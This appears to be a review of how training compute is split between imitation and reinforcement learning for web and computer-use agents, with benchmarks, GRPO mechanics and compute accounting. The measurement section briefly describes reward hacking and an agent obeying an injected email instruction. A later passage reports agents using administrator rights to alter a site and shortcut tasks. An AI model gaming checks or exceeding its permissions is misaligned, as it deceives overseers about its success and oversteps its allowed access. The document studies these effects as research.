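# Dividing training compute between imitation and reinforcement learning in web and computer-use agents: effects on generalization, reward exploitation and safety

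## How web and computer-use agents are trained, and how the cost is counted

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser, and a computer-use agent is one that operates a whole desktop. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and the model reads the screen, clicks and types until the task ends. Developers usually train these agents in two stages (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*). The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a stronger "teacher" model completing a task. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks itself and training raises the probability of the actions that led to higher reward.

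A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between these stages, and this division is called the split. In a two-stage pipeline, the split is set by the switch point, which is the copy of the model saved during SFT from which RL begins. RL that begins from a model that has already had some SFT has a warm start. The split could plausibly affect more than the final success rate. A model that has mostly copied a teacher may fail on unfamiliar websites in different ways from one that has mostly pursued a reward, and only the second has had much practice at finding flaws in a badly written reward.

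### One task, step by step

A web agent receives a goal, such as "Forward Bob's message to Alice" (an example from Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018, *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*), together with the current page. The page can be represented as a tree of HTML elements, an accessibility tree (the outline of buttons, fields and labels that software exposes to screen readers), a screenshot, or a mixture of these. BrowserGym, the browser environment released with *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), also provides the addresses of the open tabs and any error message from the last action.

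The agent responds with text, often a few lines of reasoning followed by a command such as "click" and the identifier of an element. The environment executes the command and sends the agent the updated page. This task can be done in four rounds: click Bob's message, click "Forward", type Alice's address, click "Send". A program then checks the result and gives a reward of +1 for success or −1 for failure. The first three steps receive no reward of their own, and the final reward does not directly indicate which steps contributed to the result.

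The agent also sees only the screen, not the files, server records and half-loaded pages behind it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the task as a partially observable decision process in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents for graphical user interfaces.

Three benchmarks recur in this research. MiniWoB++, which Liu and colleagues built on an earlier suite, consists of toy web pages of 160 by 210 pixels, each with one small task such as ticking the right boxes. WorkArena has 33 tasks in 19,912 variants on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for office administration. An agent might order a laptop or create an incident report, and a script then queries the database for the expected entry. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets 369 tasks in real desktop applications running inside virtual machines. Agents use the mouse and keyboard and can declare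 a task finished or impossible, and a custom script checks each task. People completed about 72% of the tasks.

### Imitation, and what happens after a mistake

Write $s_t$ for what the agent has in front of it at step $t$, $a_t$ for its action, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that action. Given $N$ demonstrations by the expert, with $s^{i}_t$ and $a^{i}_t$ the state and action at step $t$ of demonstration $i$, SFT minimizes

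$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta\big(a^{i}_t \mid s^{i}_t\big).$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model each screen the expert saw and raises the probability of what the expert did next. Every token of every demonstrated action provides a training signal, so training is stable and the model learns quickly. The weakness is that all the screens come from the expert's own path, so the model gets no training in what to do after a mistake such as opening the wrong message.

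Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on how much a learner's errors can compound. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states the expert visits, and the task lasts $T$ steps. The chance that it ever leaves the expert's path is at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case it never recovers and incurs a penalty of up to 1 at each remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. The extra penalty is then at most $T^2\epsilon$, and they note that some problems reach this rate. Going from ten steps to fifty multiplies the bound by 25. If the expert could recover from any single error with an extra penalty of at most $u$, a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches itself would incur an extra penalty of at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only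 linearly with task length. Their remedy, DAgger, aims for this second case by letting the learner act, asking the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and training on the answers.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves tighter bounds than the quadratic one, which is often quoted as if it were a law of imitation. It analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the SFT loss above. For a deterministic expert and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, the bound grows linearly with task length when every step carries a reward. When the total reward has a fixed range, as with a single pass-or-fail check at the end, the bound does not grow with task length, for a given number of demonstrations and a given complexity of the model class. The main theory assumes that the learner can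 represent the expert's behaviour, which may not be true of a small student copying a much larger teacher.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far language-model agents drift from the expert they imitate on software-repair tasks. They ran each model 50 times on ten problems, converted the history at every turn into a numerical vector, and compared the student's distribution of vectors with the expert's. After a brief dip, the distance rose sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and kept rising afterwards, although both students had already trained on the expert's demonstrations. Ten problems is a small sample, and a repository is not a web page, but the results do show drift on these tasks, and more of it in long ones. Liu and colleagues saw symptoms of drift on web pages, where agents warm-started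 on ten demonstrations per task would press "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, or tick and untick the same box in a loop. They attributed both habits to overfitting, since every demonstration ends with "Submit" while the boxes vary.

### Learning from the agent's own attempts

RL replaces the expert's states with the agent's own. Its objective is the expected reward over rollouts, a rollout being one complete attempt by the model in training:

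$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that opens the wrong message now gets practice at going back.

The simplest way to use rollouts is rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the successful ones, discards the rest and applies the SFT loss to what remains. With fresh rollouts, a reward of 1 or 0 and no discounting, this is the most basic form of RL, since a failed rollout has weight zero. It can still make a model worse. When Lauffer and colleagues fine-tuned on the student's own successful software trajectories, the smaller model gained little if anything and the larger one became much worse. A trajectory can pass the tests and still contain bad actions, and some tasks were easy enough for an agent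 to succeed after getting stuck in a loop.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also learns from failure. Shao and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Earlier methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect; as *Part I* (2025), a study of RL for language-model reasoning, explains, GRPO drops the critic and compares rollouts of the same task with one another. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

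$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

with $\bar r$ the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, and a clipping rule limits the incentive to move far in a single update.

Suppose the agent tries to forward Bob's message four times and succeeds once, with success scored 1 and failure 0. The mean score is 0.25. The deviations from it are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure, so the sample standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each deviation by 0.5 gives the successful rollout an advantage of +1.5 and each failure −0.5. Training then makes the four actions in the successful rollout more likely and each failed sequence somewhat less likely.

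Now suppose all four fail. Every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the algorithm sets all four advantages to zero. Nothing in the rewards distinguishes an attempt that reached the last click from one that opened the calendar. *TRCA* (2026), which proposes step-by-step scoring for long tasks, makes the same point: failed rollouts can differ a great deal along the way, but their final outcomes cannot rank them. Four successes teach nothing either. (If the recipe includes a penalty for straying from a reference model, that penalty still acts, but it expresses no preference among the rollouts.)

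How often this happens depends on the agent's success rate $p$. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives the chance that a group has no signal as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, if attempts are independent. For groups of four, that chance is 81% at a 5% success rate, 32% at 25%, 12.5% at 50% and 66% at 90%. SFT therefore directly affects how much RL can learn. A warm start that lifts success from 5% to 25% raises the share of informative groups from 19% to 68%. Above 50%, further gains from imitation on the same tasks reduce that share. When $p$ is zero, no group has a signal, however many attempts are sampled.

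The waste is large in real training data. Koyluoglu found that a small untrained model was either right on all eight attempts or wrong on all eight for 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems. For agents on mobile phones, *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that such groups of attempts persist through training and tend to become more common. One popular fix drops these groups from the update and draws replacements, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that this happens after the rollouts have finished, when the compute for them has already been used. Several web and computer-use systems instead choose training tasks by difficulty. Koyluoglu cites one that keeps only tasks the agent solves in one to three of four attempts.

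### Counting the compute

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, a study from the software company ServiceNow, supply the cost formula that makes splits comparable. If $t_b$ is the switch point and $T_{\mathrm{RL}}$ the number of RL steps,

$$\mathrm{FLOPs}(t_b)=F_{\mathrm{SFT}}(t_b)+F_{\mathrm{RL}}(T_{\mathrm{RL}}).$$

FLOPs are arithmetic operations, and totals are usually given in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ FLOPs). The SFT term covers training the student up to the switch point and generating the teacher's demonstrations, including failed attempts that were discarded. The RL term covers the student's rollouts and updates.

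A rough calculation shows what drives the total compute. Generating a token (a word or piece of a word) is usually estimated to take 2 operations per model parameter, and training on one to take 6. In this example, the teacher has 70 billion parameters, the student has 8 billion, and half of the teacher's attempts fail. The compute used to read the page is left out for now.

The teacher uses $2\times 70\times 10^9 = 1.4\times 10^{11}$ operations to generate each token. With half its attempts discarded as failures, and failed attempts as long as successful ones, each token kept takes $2.8\times 10^{11}$ operations. Training the student on it once adds $6\times 8\times 10^9=4.8\times 10^{10}$, for a total of about $3.3\times 10^{11}$. For an RL token, the student uses $1.6\times 10^{10}$ operations for generation and $4.8\times 10^{10}$ for training, a total of $6.4\times 10^{10}$. One exaFLOP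 therefore covers about 3 million demonstration tokens or nearly 16 million RL tokens. These counts don't measure how useful each token is for training, since demonstration tokens come only from successful attempts and many RL tokens come from failed ones.

The fivefold gap belongs to the first pass. Demonstrations are reusable, and a second pass (an epoch, in the field's vocabulary) needs no new work from the teacher:

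| Passes over the demonstrations | Operations per token trained | Relative to an RL token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 5.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.97 |

Imitation's average compute per token falls below RL's between the seventeenth and eighteenth pass over the demonstrations. For someone deciding whether to switch to RL now, the compute needed for the next step matters more than the average. Once the demonstrations exist, another pass over them takes $4.8\times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per token, which is already less than RL, but the student may have little left to learn from them.

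In the appendix deriving their compute figures, Vattikonda and colleagues add the compute the teacher uses to generate demonstrations to every SFT epoch. This is correct if the teacher generates new demonstrations each time, but if the student reuses old ones, it overstates the compute used by long SFT runs and makes an early switch to RL look better than it is. In the illustration above, twenty passes over the same demonstrations would appear to use about five times as much compute as they do.

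The compute per demonstration token also depends on the assumed failure rate. The Llama teacher in the same study succeeded on 63.2% of held-out MiniWoB++ goals and 36.0% of WorkArena ones. Using those success rates instead of one half gives about $2.7\times 10^{11}$ operations per demonstration token on MiniWoB++ and $4.4\times 10^{11}$ on WorkArena. RL can also involve discarded data. If 81% of groups carry no signal and the developer drops them before the update, each RL token used for training takes about $1.3\times 10^{11}$ operations, twice the nominal figure. Hard tasks therefore increase the compute per training token in both stages, and a weak student increases it for RL in particular.

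The crudest approximation is leaving out the compute used to read pages. Drouin and colleagues report that a ServiceNow page contains between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens of HTML even after basic cleaning, and Vattikonda and colleagues cut their input to 16,000. If an agent reads 16,000 tokens to write 200, it reads 80 tokens for each one counted here, so the true totals are far higher. The ratio between the stages should change less, because teacher and student both have to read the page.

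### Budgets other than compute

Compute is the easiest budget to put in a formula, but developers are often limited by something else, such as the number of examples, the money for annotators, or a deadline.

Human demonstrations use no teacher compute, so in the illustration an SFT token falls to $4.8\times 10^{10}$ operations, and imitation uses less compute than reinforcement learning from the first pass. That figure excludes the annotators' wages. Liu and colleagues paid crowdworkers for ten demonstrations of each MiniWoB task, whereas an earlier system had used roughly 200 per task, or ten minutes' worth. Either number is affordable for toy pages, but a demonstration in specialist accounting software needs someone who knows the software.

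Counting only the training examples that were kept leaves out the compute used on discarded attempts. Lauffer and colleagues collected trajectories that a student model began and an expert finished, and kept those that passed the tests. On one set of problems 62.3% passed, and on a harder set 12% did. A thousand kept examples therefore took about 1,600 attempts on the first set and over 8,000 on the second.

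RL usually takes more wall-clock time than SFT, because a rollout has to wait for pages to load and windows to redraw, while SFT reads stored files as fast as the processors allow. Hu and colleagues describe this latency as a bottleneck that is pushing researchers towards learned simulators of the interface. The waiting adds nothing to the FLOP count. Running many browsers or virtual machines in parallel shortens it but requires more machines. A laboratory with idle processors and no annotators has reason to switch from SFT to RL early, while one with an archive of recorded work and a slow test environment has reason to switch late, even if both train the same model for the same tasks.

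### What the studies measure

Success rate is the share of test episodes that pass the check, and interpreting it requires knowing what is in the test set. Held-out goals are new instances of task types from training, such as forwarding Carol's message to Dan when training included other forwarding requests. Held-out tasks are types the agent never trained on, though how much they differ from the training tasks depends on how researchers divide the two sets. In the MiniWoB++ split that Vattikonda and colleagues use, one test task requires the agent to tick many checkboxes, and the training set includes two other checkbox tasks. An out-of-domain test goes further by using a website or application that was absent from the training stage under discussion.

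Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, means earning the reward without doing what the task intends, or by breaking its stated limits. If the checker in the email example looked only for a sent message addressed to Alice, an agent could send her a blank one and receive the full +1. The flaw may be in a scripted checker or in a model that acts as judge. Sumyk and Kosovan give their judge model only the instruction and the final screenshot, and they single out false positives as the harmful kind of error because RL then reinforces a failed attempt. A false negative mostly slows learning.

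An agent can also do harm that earns it no reward, for instance by obeying an instruction in Bob's message to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The unsafe action rate is the share of test episodes that contain a harmful or forbidden action. Definitions of such actions vary between studies, so rates from different benchmarks cannot be compared directly. The attack success rate covers only tasks that request harm or contain a planted attack, and is the share of those tasks in which the agent completes the harm.

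All of these numbers vary from one training run to the next. A training seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data and the sampling of rollouts, so repeating the same recipe with a different seed can give a different result. (MiniWoB++ and WorkArena also use seeds to generate instances of a task, but these are separate from training seeds.) Testing adds noise too. If an agent succeeds half the time and is tested on 100 independent episodes, its measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such agents has a standard error of about 7. More test episodes reduce this error but don't measure the variation between training runs, which requires training more than once. Vattikonda and colleagues call single-seed results "noisy and misleading", but also note that most laboratories cannot afford to repeat a full sweep.

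## Experiments that vary when imitation stops and reinforcement learning begins

The most direct way to study the split is to train one model by SFT, save checkpoints along the way, and start an RL run from each checkpoint. Because the runs share a base model, demonstrations and tasks, any difference between the finished agents comes from chance or from when training switched to RL.

The meaning of the results depends on what the researchers hold constant. If total compute is fixed, a later switch leaves less for RL, so the results apply directly to dividing a compute budget. If every copy of the model gets the same amount of RL, copies that switch later use more compute overall, so the results only show which starting point for RL is best. Most published experiments give every copy the same RL run. The ServiceNow study is the main exception, because it plots success against total compute.

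### The ServiceNow study

Vattikonda and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B student on demonstrations from a Llama 3.3 70B teacher and started GRPO from checkpoints saved at regular intervals during that training. They used 99 task types for training and 23 for testing on MiniWoB++, and 24 for training and 7 for testing on WorkArena. They also ran a random sweep of 1,370 configurations to find the best RL settings. The success rates below are percentages, and those for RL are averages over the best two of ten training seeds.

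| Training | MiniWoB++, held-out goals | MiniWoB++, held-out tasks | WorkArena, held-out goals | WorkArena, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| SFT alone | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |

The two stages together beat either one alone in every column. RL alone does worst on WorkArena, where an untrained student rarely completes a task and so rarely earns a reward to learn from. If success were equally likely on every task, about 72% of groups of four attempts would contain no success even at the 8% success rate the agent reached by the end.

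RL alone also scored higher on unfamiliar WorkArena tasks than on new versions of familiar ones. According to the paper, the WorkArena test set can be easier than the training set for some agents, so the gap between the two scores is a poor measure of generalization. The test tasks are also fairly similar to the training tasks. One is to order a developer laptop, and the training set includes ordering sales, loaner and standard laptops.

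On held-out tasks, the gain from adding RL is 6.6 points on MiniWoB++ and 2.4 points on WorkArena. Each test task comes in ten versions, which makes 230 episodes on MiniWoB++ and 70 on WorkArena. If the episodes are independent and each figure comes from two training runs, the standard errors of these gains are about 3.2 and 5.3 points, so the WorkArena gain could easily be zero.

The gains on held-out goals look more reliable, although the study's appendix is unclear about whether the test had three or ten goals per task. On MiniWoB++, the gain is 12.0 points, at least four times its standard error in either case. On WorkArena, it is 7.0 points, between 1.3 and 2.3 times its standard error depending on the number of goals.

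These estimates are probably too favourable. An agent that cannot read a chart tends to fail all ten versions of the chart task, so 70 episodes across seven task types carry less information than 70 separate tasks would. Testing both agents on the same goals has the opposite effect. The estimates also leave out most of the variation between training runs. The evidence for adding RL after SFT is therefore strong on toy pages and suggestive on ServiceNow's platform, at least for new versions of familiar tasks.

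### Six exaFLOPs against eleven

On MiniWoB++, pure SFT reached its best test performance at about 11 exaFLOPs. Agents that switched to RL matched that performance at about 6 exaFLOPs, roughly 45% less compute, and then surpassed it. The authors conclude that RL should begin early but not immediately, because RL started from the base model has too few successes to learn from, while a late switch spends compute on demonstrations after their benefit has levelled off.

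The study counts the teacher's compute in every SFT epoch, so the reduction in compute is as large as reported only if the teacher wrote new demonstrations for each epoch. By the study's formulas, the teacher accounts for roughly 69% of the compute in an SFT epoch, because it runs one forward pass through 70 billion parameters, while training the student takes the equivalent of four forward passes through 8 billion.

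If the pure SFT run instead went over one fixed set of demonstrations ten times, the teacher's compute would count only once, and the run would have used about 4.2 exaFLOPs, not 11. With the same reuse, a combined run that puts 2 of its 6 exaFLOPs into SFT would still use about 5.4, more than the pure SFT run, because most of its compute goes to RL. With three passes over the demonstrations, the two runs would each use about 6 exaFLOPs.

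The ceiling is higher under either way of counting, because pure SFT had stopped improving and more imitation would not have reached 67.2%.

### The best settings depend on the amount of imitation

The sweep started RL from the base model and from two copies of it, one trained with 2.5 exaFLOPs of SFT and the other with 7.6. For each starting point, the researchers estimated which RL settings gave the best results, resampling the completed runs to account for luck. Several settings improved results from one starting point but worsened them from another.

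| RL setting | With little or no SFT | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum (choosing tasks by difficulty) | Helps when RL starts from the base model | Hurts |
| Discount rate | Above 0.9 | About 0.5 after heavy SFT |
| Comparing each attempt with its group | Raw rewards work better from the base model | Helps |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Helps | Helps less |
| Importance ratio and limits on update size | Hurt | Can stabilize training |
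| Showing the agent its error messages | Helps when there has been no SFT | Little or no benefit |

In a four-step task with a reward only at the end, a discount rate of 0.9 passes 73% of the reward back to the first click, while a rate of 0.5 passes back 12.5%. The authors suggest that the lower rate lets a heavily warm-started agent optimize more aggressively on tasks it already handles well.

The importance ratio is the probability the current model gives an action, divided by the probability the model gave it when generating the rollout. It corrects for changes in the model since then. Combined with a limit on the size of each update, it makes learning more cautious. According to the paper, this probably slows down a weak model that has a lot to learn, but protects a strong one from a damaging update.

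They are less sure why raw rewards suit the base model, and suggest that the scaling of advantages interacts with the initial weights. Another possible reason is that a base model produces many groups in which every attempt fails. These groups provide no learning signal under GRPO, whereas a raw reward of −1 still makes the model less likely to repeat the failed actions.

A sampling temperature of 0.25, which makes the agent's choices fairly predictable, was best at all three starting points. A batch size of 512 was a safe choice, and dropping groups that gave no training signal helped in most cases.

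The compute curve behind the main result uses one set of RL settings for every switch point. These settings include group comparison and no curriculum, both of which work against RL from the base model. They also include a discount rate of 0.9 and no importance ratio, which work against a late switch. These choices hurt an early warm start least, so part of the advantage of switching "early but not immediately" may come from the settings rather than from how compute was divided. A fairer test would tune RL separately for each switch point, with the same number of trial runs for each.

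Even 1,370 runs are few for that purpose, because the options in the sweep combine into about 80,000 distinct recipes and the runs were divided among three starting points. The authors acknowledge that a more exhaustive search could change their conclusions.

### The tasks that neither stage solved

On WorkArena, progress stopped at around 40% after nine or ten epochs, and 14 of the 33 task types remained completely unsolved. Even an agent that did the other 19 perfectly would average only 58%.

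Sorting and filtering lists were among the hardest tasks, and the 70B teacher struggled with them too. When the teacher fails a task, it supplies no successful demonstrations, so the student begins RL with almost no chance of succeeding at that task. Moving the switch point does not help when neither stage has a successful example to learn from. The paper suggests stronger supervision or better RL methods.

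The remaining successes need some care as well, since a few agents used administrator rights to alter the site and take shortcuts through it.

### Two versions of the advice, and a second model

Earlier accounts of the study gave a more exact recommendation. In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, Vattikonda and colleagues report 240 configurations, not 1,370, and advise spending one third of the compute on teacher demonstrations and the rest on RL. They report a 6-point improvement on MiniWoB++, a 45% saving in GPU costs, and a 60% reduction in the gap to GPT-4o on WorkArena. Their ICML 2025 listing gives the same figures.

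The revised version of February 2026 keeps the 45% figure but advises only switching early. It also states that the student still trails proprietary models on WorkArena. The vaguer advice is better founded, because a fraction such as one third depends on the sizes of the teacher and student, how often the teacher fails, and how reused demonstrations are counted. In the ten-pass example above, the combined run spends a third of its compute on SFT by the study's formulas, but only about a quarter if the teacher's work is counted once.

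An appendix repeats the compute curve with a different student, Qwen2.5 7B, over two seeds. Early switching again gave the most success for the compute used, and only the combined runs improved by more than 30% on both held-out goals and held-out tasks. After the switch, these runs used rejection fine-tuning instead of GRPO, so the student learned only from its own successes. The result therefore supports moving early from the teacher's data to the student's own attempts, but it doesn't test the GRPO recipe again.

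### One to five epochs in a simulated app

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a cheaper experiment in an artificial app whose pages form a tree. Clicking an icon opens another page, and a typical task is to get from page 0 to page 6. The icons have unusual pictures and random names, so the model cannot rely on its knowledge of ordinary software. Below the home page, the tree splits into five branches. Two provide routes for SFT, two provide routes for RL, and one is for testing. However, the SFT data also includes the single-click connections in all five branches.

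The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, for between one and five epochs of SFT and started single-turn RL from each of the five copies. In this RL stage, the model saw a recorded history up to some point in a task and proposed the next action eight times, and GRPO compared the proposals. Each proposal earned points for the right type of action, a click inside the right icon, the right name for that icon and the correct format. The model therefore got feedback on individual actions but never had to continue from a screen its own mistakes had led to.

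The copy with one epoch of SFT started RL with a lower reward, learned faster, and levelled off at the highest reward of the five. The authors attribute this to plasticity, meaning that a lightly trained model can still change its behaviour in response to reward.

Unequal compute budgets cannot explain why the five-epoch copy ended lower than the one-epoch copy. An SFT run took three to four GPU hours, and single-turn RL took about 48. If training time grows with the number of epochs, the five-epoch copy used around 30% more compute in total.

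The authors recommend a moderate amount of SFT, but they tested nothing below one epoch. Their results show that more SFT was worse between one and five epochs, but not what amount is best. Half an epoch might have been better still, or it might have left the model unable to navigate at all. The comparison also relies on reward during training, which can be a poor guide to success on new tasks.

### Four starting points on live websites

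*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model that works from screenshots, on about 2,200 tasks on real websites. For the warm start, the model imitated 412 successful trajectories from a 235-billion-parameter teacher, spread over 70 websites. During RL, GPT-4.1 judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

They first compared RL from the base model with RL from the warm-started one. Although both runs eventually reached similar training rewards, the warm-started agent stayed about 10 points ahead throughout on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The difference was largest on hard tasks, where RL added 22.3 points to the warm-started model and 2.3 to the base model.

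Yang and colleagues then ran RL from four starting points:

- the base model, with no SFT
- one epoch on the small set of about 400 trajectories
- three epochs on the same small set, which was their default
- three epochs on a larger set of about 1,900 trajectories

RL produced better agents from all three warm starts than from the base model. The warm start with the most SFT used more demonstrations than the default, with the same number of passes over them and the same kind of RL. It began RL relatively strong, but its improvement soon levelled off and it finished below the default.

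Quantity is only one possible reason, because the researchers had also selected the larger set less strictly, and it covered a broader range of tasks, though it came from the same teacher. They suggest that heavier imitation, especially of less selective data, may reduce plasticity or push the model towards habits that are hard to improve with RL. Separating the effect of quantity from that of selection would require a run on 1,900 trajectories chosen as carefully as the 412, or one on 412 chosen as loosely as the 1,900.

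Experiments like this are expensive, which helps explain why there are so few. The main RL run took about 300 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, and a typical run needed 43,200 calls to the judge, costing about $545. A sweep over five or six switch points with three seeds each would require 15 to 18 such runs.

The ServiceNow, GUI Exploration Lab and OpenWebRL experiments together cover student models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on toy pages, one office platform, a simulated app and a set of live websites. In all three, RL after a shorter SFT stage can beat RL after a longer one. None of the experiments tests this on a large model. A stronger base model completes more tasks before any training, so it may need less SFT for RL to get going, but that is an untested guess.

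### Less room to improve, or less ability to improve

RL often adds less after a long SFT stage. This may be because the model has fewer mistakes left to correct, or because imitation has made it harder to change. The gain from RL would be small in either case, so researchers need to compare final performance to tell the two apart. If the model merely had less room to improve, it should end at least as high as one with less SFT.

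*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports a smaller gain from RL after better SFT, which can be explained by the model having less room to improve. The paper studies grounding, the skill of finding the element on a screen that an instruction refers to. After SFT on a carefully built set of human demonstrations, RL raised a 3-billion-parameter model's overall score from 58.2 to 62.1. RL added considerably more to models trained on other datasets. The authors suggest that good SFT leaves fewer errors for RL to fix, but they say explicitly that they are not claiming strong models cannot benefit from RL.

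The OpenWebRL result is harder to explain that way, because the heavily trained model ended lower. In GUI Exploration Lab, the copies with more SFT also ended with lower reward.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared its checkpoints from epochs 2 and 32. The extra 30 epochs raised its first-attempt success on a standard test only from 15.2% to 15.8%, but they made the model almost certain of every token it wrote. Its token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, fell from 0.184 to 0.024.

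GRPO compares several answers to the same problem, so it has little to compare when a model writes nearly the same answer every time. The checkpoint from epoch 32 improved much less under RL than the one from epoch 2, both on problems like those in training and on different ones. Its weights also changed less, even though its gradients were larger.

The same researchers then tried to undo the damage before RL began. They blended the over-trained model's weights with those of the base model and reset the neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. RL worked again on these models, in mathematics and on agent tasks. This is better evidence than a correlation between long SFT and poor RL, because the researchers changed the supposed cause directly. It also means a developer who has run SFT for too long may not have to start over.

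The ServiceNow data only partly fit this account. Entropy also fell during SFT, but most of the drop came at the beginning, and the decline after that was slow. If low entropy were the whole problem, it should have hurt runs that switched to RL early nearly as much as those that switched late.

### Tool-use agents: warm starts that fail

Developers of agents that call software tools through text must similarly choose when to switch from SFT to reinforcement learning, and some of the results are less favourable to SFT. These agents don't operate a screen, so the results are only indirect evidence about web and computer-use agents.

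*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) compares three starting points for a 4-billion-parameter model, each followed by 300 steps of GRPO with identical settings: the base model, a copy trained on an expert's trajectories, and a copy trained on written critiques. The copy trained on trajectories earned more reward in training than the base model but did no better on held-out tasks. The copy trained on critiques beat both by around 5% and took about 60 steps to match the base model's best result.

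In that experiment, the expert demonstrated the same tasks that the model later practiced in RL. The authors suspect that SFT taught the model patterns specific to those tasks and that RL then strengthened them. This would explain why training reward was high but performance elsewhere did not improve. It cannot be the only way SFT does harm, because GUI Exploration Lab took its SFT and RL routes from different branches and still found that more SFT was worse.

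SFT can also damage an agent before RL begins. In *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge* (2026), the base model completed 28 of 177 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. It completed only 2 after SFT on 770 individual turns, and 1 after SFT on 4,288 turns. A third version, trained on whole trajectories, got stuck in loops. The training loss had fallen as expected. The authors therefore started RL from the base model on AppWorld, but they found that SFT was a usable starting point on an airline customer service benchmark.

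Vattikonda and colleagues found that a warm start helped a great deal, but the AppWorld result shows that this benefit is not guaranteed. The quality and format of the demonstrations matter as well as their number, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that their subject matter does too. It compares two models that had different warm starts followed by identical RL. Both models' performance declined outside the RL training domain, but less so in domains that the SFT data had covered, including WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Two developers could therefore divide compute the same way and get different agents because they used different SFT data.

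### How little imitation is too little

RL can also start too soon. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) has one of the finest-grained tests of this, with RL runs starting after 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of a full SFT stage. In the 21% run, the reward stayed at zero throughout, as one would expect from GRPO when no attempt succeeds.

The minimum depended on what the model could see. A model that saw the current state of the task began to improve from the 43% copy. A model that saw only a list of its past actions stayed at zero from that copy, and even with a full SFT stage it never reached the level the first model reached from 43%. A web agent normally sees the current page, so it is closer to the first case, but the result still suggests that a switch point that works with one way of presenting the page may not work with another.

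In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), RL runs on a 30-billion-parameter model started from checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16 of SFT. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed. The probabilities computed during training differed from those computed when the model generated its attempts, and this discrepancy was about five times larger for the epoch-16 checkpoint than for the epoch-8 one. GRPO relies on comparing such probabilities, so the discrepancy makes its updates unreliable.

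Unlike some studies, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found no point at which more SFT hurt later RL. RL did poorly when it started after 1,000 steps of SFT, much better after 2,000, and no worse after 4,000. SFT taught the model basic skills and RL trained it to combine them, so the model still had something new to learn from RL however well it had learned its SFT data. 4,000 steps may also have been too few to do damage. Epochs and steps are poor units for comparing studies, because the same number can mean light training on a large dataset or memorization of a small one.

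### Choosing a switch point without trying them all

Developers would like to identify a good switch point before running RL. Training loss is not enough to do this, as the AppWorld agents show. Success rate is a better guide, but it can also mislead. The OpenWebRL model with the most SFT had a high success rate when RL began but ended below the default.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* proposes monitoring two other quantities during SFT: the length of the model's attempts and pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass@k shows whether the model can still find a solution by trying different things, which RL depends on. In the mathematics experiment of *When RL Fails after SFT*, the over-trained copy had the best first-attempt score, but repeated attempts added only 11.2 points to it, against 15.3 for the copy from epoch 2. The least-trained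 copy gained 13.7 points, but its first-attempt score was only 9.7%. The epoch 2 copy did best with several attempts and also made better use of RL than the over-trained copy.

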